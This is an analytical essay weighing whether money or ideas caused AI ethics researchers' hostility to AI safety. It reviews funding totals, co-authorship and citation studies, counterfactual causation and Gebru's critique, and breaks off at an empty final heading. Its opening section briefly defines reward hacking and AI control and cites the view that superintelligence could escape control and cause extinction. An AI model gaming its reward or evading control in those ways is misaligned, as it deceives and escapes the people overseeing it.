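# Did AI ethics researchers turn against AI safety because of its funders or its ideas?

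## The two fields and who paid for them

AI safety and AI ethics are research fields concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI under control and prevent catastrophe; the part of the field discussed here grew out of a worry that AI might one day kill everyone. AI ethics researchers study discrimination, exploitation, unaccountable decisions and other harms to people and groups, mostly from systems already in use. Many of them have been openly hostile to AI safety, although both groups want AI companies to take more care. Observers disagree about whether AI safety's rich donors or its ideas provoked this hostility.

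### What each field studies, and where

AI safety researchers typically fear a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this concern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that a superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic, turned such fears into an engineering agenda of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Another is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work people cannot fully check. Researchers have since added interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control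 (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do).

AI ethics researchers start with a different kind of failure. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on its own prejudiced past decisions. The model may work exactly as intended and still turn down the same people. An AI ethics researcher would ask whose data went into the model, who gains from it, and whom a rejected applicant can hold to account. These questions come partly from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how society and technology shape each other, and partly from critical theory, a group of approaches that examine how ideas and institutions sustain domination. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

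The two fields also grew up in different institutions. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, outside any university. Bostrom worked at Oxford, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016, but most academics long regarded AI safety as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer. (Transformer covers AI, and its main funder is also the largest donor to AI safety.) So AI safety built its own institutions. Newcomers pass through training programmes such as MATS, then take jobs at non-profits such as Redwood Research or inside the AI companies. Much of their work appears as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. AI ethics has a more conventional academic base, with two conferences of its own, FAccT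 and AIES. It also has independent institutes such as AI Now, Data & Society and DAIR, and teams inside technology companies.

The two fields are about the same size at the big conferences. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, and counted 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The count is rough because it omits the preprints and forum posts where safety researchers do much of their arguing, and its safety category includes ordinary computer security as well as work motivated by fear of extinction.

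### Four ideas behind AI safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the supposed ability of one system to do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. People define it differently and disagree about whether the notion makes sense.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half the world would not qualify if civilisation recovered.

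Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that future people count as much as present ones and there could be vastly more of them, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction may outweigh very large benefits today. People can fear AI without accepting this argument, for example because they expect a catastrophe within ten years and worry about people now alive.

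Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Its early members gave mainly to causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and many later concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was a better use of money. According to Transformer, effective altruists do only a small part of the work on global health but dominate AI safety, partly because they started working on it so early.

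### The money behind AI safety

The first large gift came from Elon Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The institute, a non-profit that the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn co-founded, had held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, before the gift. The money supported 37 projects, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, including a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

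Open Philanthropy, which added money to that round, soon became a far more important funder than Musk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started it to give away their fortune. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also funds other causes, including global health and animal welfare, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

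Tallinn has given steadily on a smaller scale, and since 2019 he has done so through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, puts the fund's giving for 2025 at $35 million.

The FTX Future Fund was much shorter-lived. It was the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the most prominent backers of effective altruism. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, non-profits lost promised grants they had counted on, and some had to return money they had already received, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The fund's announced grants would therefore overstate how much money AI safety researchers ended up with.

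The newest sources of money are AI companies and their staff. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million. The foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Anthropic's wealth is larger and harder to classify. The company went public on November 19, 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund holding 5% of its shares. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that this stake was worth about $74 billion on November 23. The seven co-founders have also promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, although the company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees have pledged about $23 billion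 more, and the company matches their pledges.

Almost none of this money can be counted as AI safety funding yet. Neither the fund nor the founders have earmarked their money for the field, and the fund's announcement mentions helping workers who lose out to AI as a possible use. Most staff cannot sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Outsiders may also struggle to trace the money later. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that the fund is a company, not a foundation, so it need not file public tax returns, though Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities. Transformer expects AI safety non-profits to receive substantial donations from the staff, many of whom share their outlook. Some will refuse the money, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives.

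### The money behind AI ethics

AI ethics gets funding from older foundations with broad social aims. In October 2025 ten of them launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. MacArthur chairs the group with Omidyar Network, whose money came from the eBay fortune. The other members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Kapor foundations. Their five priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, so much of the money will go to work outside AI ethics, such as protecting artists' copyright or helping schools adopt AI.

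The grants that clearly reach AI ethics are modest. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the coalition's first pooled awards, which include $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR, the institute of computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of AI safety's best-known critics. Data & Society received $3 million to lead a project on giving communities a say in AI. MacArthur's separate grants, listed in its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, include $2 million for AI Now, $500,000 for Data & Society and $2 million for the London School of Economics.

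Universities and technology companies have paid for much of the rest through salaries. Google, for example, employed Gebru until 2020. A professor of law or sociology who writes about biased algorithms may need no outside donor, so philanthropic totals don't count that work.

### How far the totals compare

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
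| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Humanity AI, ten foundations | grants began in autumn | $100 million, as a yearly average of the pledge | MacArthur Foundation |

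All the rows except the last are for AI safety. Including smaller funders, the bulletin's figures total about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. On the closest comparison available, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about ten times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the ten foundations of Humanity AI together plan to spend in an average year on everything they count as AI and society. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, exceeds that yearly average.

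The gap is probably large, but the ratio is uncertain. The bulletin's numbers are often guesses and count some money twice, once when a big donor gives it to a smaller fund and again when that fund passes it on. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, while the funder's own figure is $351 million. Transformer's article on insularity gives only $205 million for a period that began in January 2024, well below the funder's own total for 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to publish a total for the AI ethics field, and the ten foundations also make grants outside Humanity AI. Neither field's figures include what companies spend on in-house research, which must be a very large amount for AI safety.

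ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Ford, which funds AI ethics, has bought a stake in Anthropic, as has the Nathan Cummings Foundation. These investments complicate the idea that the two fields have separate funders. AI safety also had much less to spend in 2022 and 2023, when the angriest public exchanges took place, than in 2026, the billion-dollar year.

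### The quarrel from 2015 to 2026

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that would build AGI for the benefit of humanity. Some of the people backing concern about AI were now also backing efforts to build it.

In December 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. AI safety donors had no part in the dispute. Gebru founded DAIR a year later.

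FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Within weeks of the collapse, Gebru published an article in Wired criticizing effective altruism and its influence on AI research.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Musk was among the signatories. AI safety was now front-page news, and Gebru and three colleagues quickly published a hostile reply.

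By 2026 the two fields had a joint conference, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but Roytburg and Miller reported there that members of the two fields still seldom wrote papers together. Suspicion of effective altruist money has also continued since FTX collapsed. The day after Anthropic went public, the journalist Shultz (2026) wrote of the movement's newly rich adherents, "I do not consider this to be a good thing," in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

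Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published within days of the pause letter, contained both of the usual explanations for the hostility. One of its two writers argued that rich technologists such as Musk and Moskovitz had bought an outsized influence over how people talk about AI, and that harms such as the poor working conditions of data labellers got little attention as a result. If money is the root of the hostility, an AI safety field funded by ordinary research grants would have met with disagreement and not much worse. The same article quoted the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who objected to the letter's ideas, writing that it "presents a speculative, futuristic risk" and distracts from real problems. AI ethics researchers would have turned against AI safety whoever had paid for it if such ideas are the root.

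## Disagreement, separation and hostility

Money and ideas are rival explanations of hostility, but people often support them with evidence only of disagreement or separation. Two groups disagree when they hold different views, and they are separate when they do not work together. Hostility means publicly attacking the other field's legitimacy. Each can exist without the others. Botanists and astronomers rarely work together but have no quarrel, and economists who disagree about the minimum wage may still write papers together. So whatever keeps the two AI fields apart, such as their different conferences, need not have caused hostility.

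### Disagreement

The researchers may disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents rated four risks, including biased decisions, the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Technical, social and governance researchers rated the size of these risks similarly, and the only clear difference was that governance researchers thought them more imminent. Bo and colleagues conclude that the two sides broadly agree about what matters, and that a lack of contacts and knowledge keeps the fields apart.

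The survey by Bo and colleagues probably overstates the harmony. They recruited mainly through the joint conference of the two fields, which the angriest people on either side are unlikely to attend. They also grouped researchers by discipline, and a technical researcher may work on either fairness or loss of control, so the survey does not directly compare safety with ethics. The rating combined a risk's likelihood with its severity, so two people could give human extinction the same score while disagreeing about how likely it is.

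Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that one of the main differences between the two groups is how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. On their reading, safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this has a negligible chance of happening in the foreseeable future. They add that this disagreement affects whether each side believes the other is acting in good faith. If so, ideas could lead to hostility without any influence from funders, because people who think a danger is imaginary may start to question why intelligent people keep warning about it.

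### Separation

Roytburg and Miller, who counted the papers in each field, also measured separation by co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked every pair who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field, compared with about half if the field labels had been assigned at random.

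In the same data, 2,328 of those 4,564 authors (51%) had worked on both subjects, which seems to point the other way. This is a generous count, because one keyword from each list was enough to qualify. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring software that mentioned testing would count as partly about safety. Still, it is odd that half the authors could belong to both fields while more than four-fifths of the links stayed inside one.

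The explanation is that the 83.1% figure for collaborations within one field has no separate category for authors who work on both. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stayed within safety and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within ethics. For every link between the fields, that means about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links are within one field. That is 83.1%, with no links left over for a third group. Leaving out the mixed authors would have removed every link between the fields, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one side. Their statement that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field cannot be right on their own definitions.

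Some of the clustering is also automatic, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share papers. Co-authors would tend to have the same label even if they ignored field when choosing collaborators. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which does not correct for this.

Roytburg and Miller did check some of their method by hand. The keywords alone had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model to filter out irrelevant papers. Two people then reviewed 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the result, 0.925, as a Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so it looks like the plain rate of agreement. Either way, the model seems to have been good at removing irrelevant papers, but the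 keywords still determined which field each paper was assigned to.

Roytburg and Miller's other measurements suggest a milder separation. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs connect within five steps, so ethics researchers are at least as remote from one another as from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, and most networks of this shape would depend on a few people.

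The fields are separate, though less so than the 83.1% figure suggests, and some of the likely reasons have little to do with donors. According to Transformer, safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time on formal papers, and many think they have to work at a company to study the best models. The first reason is an idea about the future, and the second is about access. Cost also matters. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed gave up a $300,000 study with human participants after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A shortage of grants can therefore discourage technical researchers from using social science methods, whoever the donors are. Only one interviewee, a governance researcher, spoke directly about the imbalance between the fields, saying of the joint conference that "the safety groups have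 money and presence".

### Hostility

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to measuring hostility. They collected 3,555 papers. The ethics half is everything the AIES and FAccT conferences published from 2018 to July 2025. The safety half combines an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it discussed the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined both fields' concerns. Treating 3 and 4 as high on each scale sorts the papers into four types.

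| Type of paper | Discusses the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | little | little | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | little | much | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | much | much | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | much | little | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged and only 32 were confrontational, 26 from ethics and six from safety. Ethics researchers mention the other field less often than safety researchers do, so frequency of mention does not explain the imbalance. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers were confrontational. This fits the common impression that ethics researchers do most of the attacking, but 26 papers over seven and a half years is very few.

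Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labels are harsher than their scores justify. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the category includes any paper that never mentions the other field, which is true of three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. An engineer who measures errors in facial recognition without mentioning extinction is hardly refusing to engage with safety. They define radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, but a courteous paper that argues against the other field at length would get the same scores. One of their examples is a paper arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work well, when many systems in use do not. That objection is substantive and need not be hostile.

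The scoring was also fairly uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their results with the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they were convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check. They also reviewed only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified even 3% of that group, it missed more papers than it placed in any one of the other three types.

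The main limitation of both bibliographic studies is that they cover only research papers, while most of the quarrel took place on Twitter, in magazines and in open letters. A critic might attack AI safety online every day but publish only technical work on fairness. The 32 papers therefore probably understate the hostility, and nobody seems to have made a comparable count of posts or articles.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that private funding, lobbying, geopolitics and social differences between the communities "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation", and suggest elsewhere that moral ideologies may also contribute to the divide. They tested none of these possibilities, so their study is not evidence that money caused the hostility, though people sometimes cite it as such.

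The way people have treated each other is another possible cause, separate from money and ideas. Bristow and colleagues sort ethics researchers' complaints into five kinds: weak evidence, a narrow membership, a lack of integrity, an unfair share of resources, and maltreatment. Under maltreatment they list safety supporters who belittled work on algorithmic harm, and companies that punished people for raising such harms and now spend heavily on safety. Safety researchers complain in turn that critics call them alarmist or pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments. Insults can prolong a dispute after its original cause has gone. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so outsiders cannot check every case they describe.

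### Was there ever a schism?

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", as many journalists have. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the paper over which Gebru left Google, rejected that word in a July 2023 post, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. She argued that the two fields had never been united.

The histories of the two fields support Bender. They developed in different institutions, and Bristow and colleagues trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century control theory, which they don't include among the origins of AI ethics. If the fields began separately, no later event is needed to explain their separation. The hostility still needs an explanation, because researchers can work separately for years without attacking one another.

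Bender's post also shows how hard it can be to separate objections to money from objections to ideas. Bristow and colleagues quote its claim that elites are unlikely to be harmed by AI unless everyone else is harmed first, which would explain why extinction interests them more than discrimination. On this account, wealth shapes which ideas rich people find convincing. A critic who accepts this account objects to the idea partly because of who believes it, and may not be able to say whether the complaint is about money.

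### What would make money or ideas the cause?

One common test of a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains the claim that event c caused event e by the conditional "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". David Lewis's 1973 theory, the best known of this kind, compares the actual world with similar possible worlds. By this test, rich donors were a cause of the hostility if it would be absent from a world as much like ours as possible in which AI safety had no rich donors.

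More than one cause can pass this test. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, so both pass. Perhaps critics would have ignored odd ideas with no money behind them and tolerated rich donors with ordinary ideas, but could not accept the combination. Money and ideas would then both be causes, and arguing about which was the real one would be pointless.

The test can also fail to detect a cause. Suppose two wildfires meet and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if one of the fires had been absent, so the test implies that neither caused the damage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Hitchcock (2007) reports that many of them, though not Lewis, regard such cases as counterexamples to the idea that an effect must depend on its cause, and that no attempt to solve the problem has been entirely satisfactory. The rift could also be overdetermined.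 If the ideas and the donors were each enough to provoke hostility, removing the donors would change nothing, and someone might wrongly conclude that the money played no part.

Bristow and colleagues write that tensions between the two fields had existed for several years and became more salient with the open letters and press coverage of 2023. The pause letter therefore looks like a trigger. A trigger explains why a conflict broke out when it did, but if the underlying cause was already there, some other event would have set it off before long. The collapse of FTX may have been a trigger as well. A scandal about money can trigger a quarrel whose underlying cause is ideas, so dates alone can't show whether the underlying cause was the funders or the ideas.

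"Money" also covers several possible causes. Critics may object to its source, for example because they think nobody should have a billionaire's power over research. They would then object to a small grant as well as a large one. Or they may object to the amount, because AI safety receives so much more than they do. They would then be just as annoyed by a government grant of the same size. Or they may object to the effects, such as the jobs, press coverage and access to politicians that the money buys. They would then have little objection to a donor whose grants achieved nothing. Evidence for one of these objections does not necessarily support the others.

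Explanations of the rift are seldom exact about the role of funding. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, writes that financial interests contribute to the divide but that it would be simplistic to blame them alone. She traces it mainly to different theories of knowledge. She argues that safety researchers tend towards functionalism and judge a system by what it does, while ethics researchers tend towards constructivism, the view that people build knowledge within a society and its history. She may well be right, but she does not say whether financial interests were necessary for the hostility or only slightly intensified a quarrel that would have happened anyway. Her argument does not depend on the answer.

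### Reasons, motives and origins

The reasons critics give for their hostility are useful but imperfect evidence of its causes. People choose reasons that will persuade their audience. Journal reviewers expect an author to address the other side's claims, so resentment about grants may go unpublished. Online, critics may blame money more than it deserves, because an unpopular billionaire is easier to attack than an argument about probability. People also misjudge their own motives, and a long quarrel can change how they remember its beginning. Gebru's account of her own motives is valuable because she was there, but the same doubts apply to it.

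Critics' behavior can help test their stated reasons. A critic who objects to a donor's money on principle should also object when the donor supports a cause the critic likes, and one who objects to the ideas should be just as critical of people who hold them without any grant. If a critic does neither, the stated reason is probably incomplete.

We also learn little about who is right from people's motives. Judging a claim true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy. If a tobacco company paid for a study that found smoking harmless, readers should examine the study very carefully, but the payment would not prove the result wrong. A claim's origin does matter when readers cannot check the claim and have to trust whoever made it. It also helps explain why researchers studied one question and neglected another.

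Both sides are prone to the fallacy of judging ideas by their origins or by their supporters' motives. Bristow and colleagues point out that a research field can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions, so the history of AI safety does not settle whether AI is dangerous. They also report that some safety supporters dismiss ethics researchers' concerns as arguments about status. Even if envy motivated every critic, their objections to AI safety could still be correct.

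### Four imagined histories

These explanations are easier to tell apart by comparing what each predicts for four hypothetical histories in which AI ethics begins with the same people and beliefs as in ours.

In the first case, AI safety has the same ideas and the same budget, but the money comes from public science agencies and old foundations. In the second, it has the same ideas and no money, so its members write books and blog posts in their spare time. In the third, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Musk and Bankman-Fried spend the same amount on other ideas, such as preventing faults in hospital and aviation software, and nobody they fund talks about AGI or extinction. In the fourth, AI safety keeps its ideas and its donors, but other donors give AI ethics just as much.

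| Imagined history | If the cause is who the donors are | If the cause is the gap in funding | If the cause is ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ideas, other donors | little hostility | hostility | hostility |
| Same ideas, no money | little hostility | little hostility | hostility, if the ideas become well known |
| Same donors, other ideas | hostility | hostility | little hostility |
| Both fields equally funded | hostility | little hostility | hostility |

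If critics object to the effects of AI safety's funding, what would satisfy them depends on which effect they mind. If they mind that AI safety gets most of the attention from journalists and politicians, equal funding would satisfy them only if it brought ethics researchers equal attention. If they mind the lobbying, new donors who paid for the same lobbying would not satisfy them.

Imagining a history in which AI safety had no money is a weaker test than it looks. Without grants there would be no training programmes or institutes, and perhaps few critics would ever hear of the field. They would not attack a field they had not heard of, so a lack of hostility would fit the ideas explanation as well as the money explanation. A fair version would have the ideas become famous without funding, for example through a bestselling book. Arguments from real history have the same problem. If hostility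 grew as AI safety got richer, the money may have caused offence, or it may just have exposed more people to ideas they found offensive.

Ethics and safety researchers would still disagree in any counterfactual history where their ideas stayed the same. They would probably still work separately in all of these histories too, since their different training, conferences and publishing habits do not depend on who the donors are. Equal funding might reduce this separation a little by paying for joint studies.

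If either the donors or the ideas would have been enough to cause the rift, hostility appears in all four histories. The explanation that blames the ideas alone differs only where the donors stay and the ideas change, since it predicts no hostility there. If hostility needed both these donors and these ideas, it appears only where the fields are equally funded. The explanation that blames the donors alone differs from this only by also predicting hostility where the donors stay and the ideas change.

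People who argue about the rift would learn more by imagining that the same donors had funded something other than AI safety than by imagining, as they usually do, that the money was absent. This alternative is also the hardest to imagine, since the donors funded AI safety largely because they believed its ideas. If they had funded something else, they would have held different beliefs, and critics might have viewed them differently.

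## The objection to the money

The best-known case against AI safety's funders is Gebru's November 2022 Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. We Count, an online library of readings on AI, describes its subject as effective altruism's impact on AI research, "creating a race to develop harmful AI systems". Gebru wrote about how Bankman-Fried and other rich donors had affected AI, while most reporters were asking what he had done with FTX customers' deposits.

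### Gebru's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Billionaires who sympathise with effective altruism pay for work meant to ensure that AGI helps humanity instead of destroying it.
2. "Research priorities follow the funding", so AI researchers move towards whatever these donors want.
3. The work speeds up the building of large AI systems that already hurt people, especially those in marginalised groups.
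4. The money therefore does harm, whatever the donors intend.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the funded work speeds up harmful systems. Without that claim, it would apply to any successful research charity, since donors to cancer research also hope their money will attract scientists. But Gebru's objection to the money also depends partly on an objection to the ideas, because whether the money does harm overall depends on what one believes about AI. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone could accept all of her facts about who paid whom and still think the donors should have started sooner.

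### Who paid for OpenAI and Anthropic

Gebru's main example was OpenAI. She wrote that Silicon Valley elites including Musk and the investor Peter Thiel had founded it and committed $1 billion. This is nearly right, but Thiel was a backer, not a founder, and the $1 billion was a joint pledge that also included Altman, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian company Infosys. OpenAI later said it received only about $130 million in donations. Musk and Thiel had both spoken at effective altruist conferences, but neither was much of an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy is a better link between OpenAI and the movement. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and got a seat on the board.

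Most of the money behind OpenAI's large language models came from outside effective altruism. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, a year before OpenAI released GPT-3, and expected a commercial return. Google was already building large language models of its own, which is why Gebru was writing about their dangers while she worked there. The race to build these models would probably have happened without effective altruists, though perhaps later.

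Gebru correctly wrote that most of the $704 million Anthropic had raised came from effective altruist billionaires such as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Tallinn led a first round of $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt also invested. Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million in 2022, and about $500 million of that came from his own companies. But all these investors were buying shares, which, unlike grants, could make them richer.

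Anthropic had not released a product when Gebru's article appeared, so the $704 million had not yet paid for a harmful system that the public could use. Later events supported her better, since Anthropic is now one of the leading developers of large AI models, and its early backers chose it largely because they shared its founders' worries about safety. The founders usually defend their work by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so cautious people should be among those who do it. Whether their backers sped up the race depends on how fast Google, Microsoft and other developers would have moved without them, which nobody knows.

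Some safety research has helped to sell AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including some who worried about losing control of AI, developed the method in 2017 to make systems follow human wishes. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which it released in the same week as Gebru's article. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly book chapter, describes a tension in trying to make AI safer through the same companies that are making it more capable. But this doesn't show that everything the donors pay for speeds up AI. The study of autonomous weapons in Musk's first round of grants, for example, probably didn't.

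### How the community grew

Funding could shape researchers' priorities in several ways. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, examined them in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the online journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforced each other.

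Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, that she and her colleagues began with the FTX Future Fund. They looked at four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, join a campus group and then consult 80,000 Hours, a careers service for effective altruists. It ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and long recommended AI safety as a neglected one. Its job board lists posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums, members quickly build on one another's unreviewed research.

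Prizes were the most direct use of money. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead said the FTX Future Fund would offer prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. He later added that the fund was very unlikely to pay because FTX had gone bankrupt. Gebru's example was an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that offered $100,000 in best paper awards. She said she had never seen that much prize money in any academic field.

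The fund also paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Ahmed described these grants in a group interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), and said that some professors saw them as ordinary grants and never asked about the ideology behind them. Ahmed's account suggests that funding can change what people study without changing their beliefs.

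But money wasn't the only attraction. Ahmed told Overthink that much of the community's work is voluntary, and that people wearing effective altruist merchandise would tell her they just liked the community. She and her colleagues also chose to study only AI safety. Economists and physicists have career advice, prizes and unreviewed preprints too, so without a comparison it is hard to say how unusual AI safety is. The study makes a good case that the money helped the ideas spread, but it doesn't estimate how far they would have spread without the money.

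### Does the money set the agenda?

Critics make at least five different objections to AI safety's funding. The most general is that donors decide which questions researchers ask. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* gives this some support, describing the philanthropy as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues" and noting that funders get little useful feedback because the disasters they fear may lie far in the future. A donor who buys malaria nets can count deaths to learn whether a plan has failed, but an AI safety donor has to rely much more on judgement, so the donor's own beliefs have more influence.

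Researchers may also censor themselves for fear of losing funding, even if no donor ever withdraws it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the methods of existential risk research in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over matters including whether to publish the paper and whether donors might stop funding them and their institutions.

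On the other hand, Open Philanthropy has paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it held a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries. Schukraft, who organised the contest, wrote elsewhere that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was, though he did not think they had moved the judges' views very much. The contest is evidence that Open Philanthropy did not simply buy agreement. But it also chose the questions, so even a brilliant essay on the wages of data labellers would have had little chance of winning.

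This objection applies to any donor large enough to dominate a field, including a government agency, but it has little force against someone who gives $10,000. It would also apply to Google, which paid Gebru's old team and objected to one of the team's papers.

### Do rich donors choose ideas that leave them alone?

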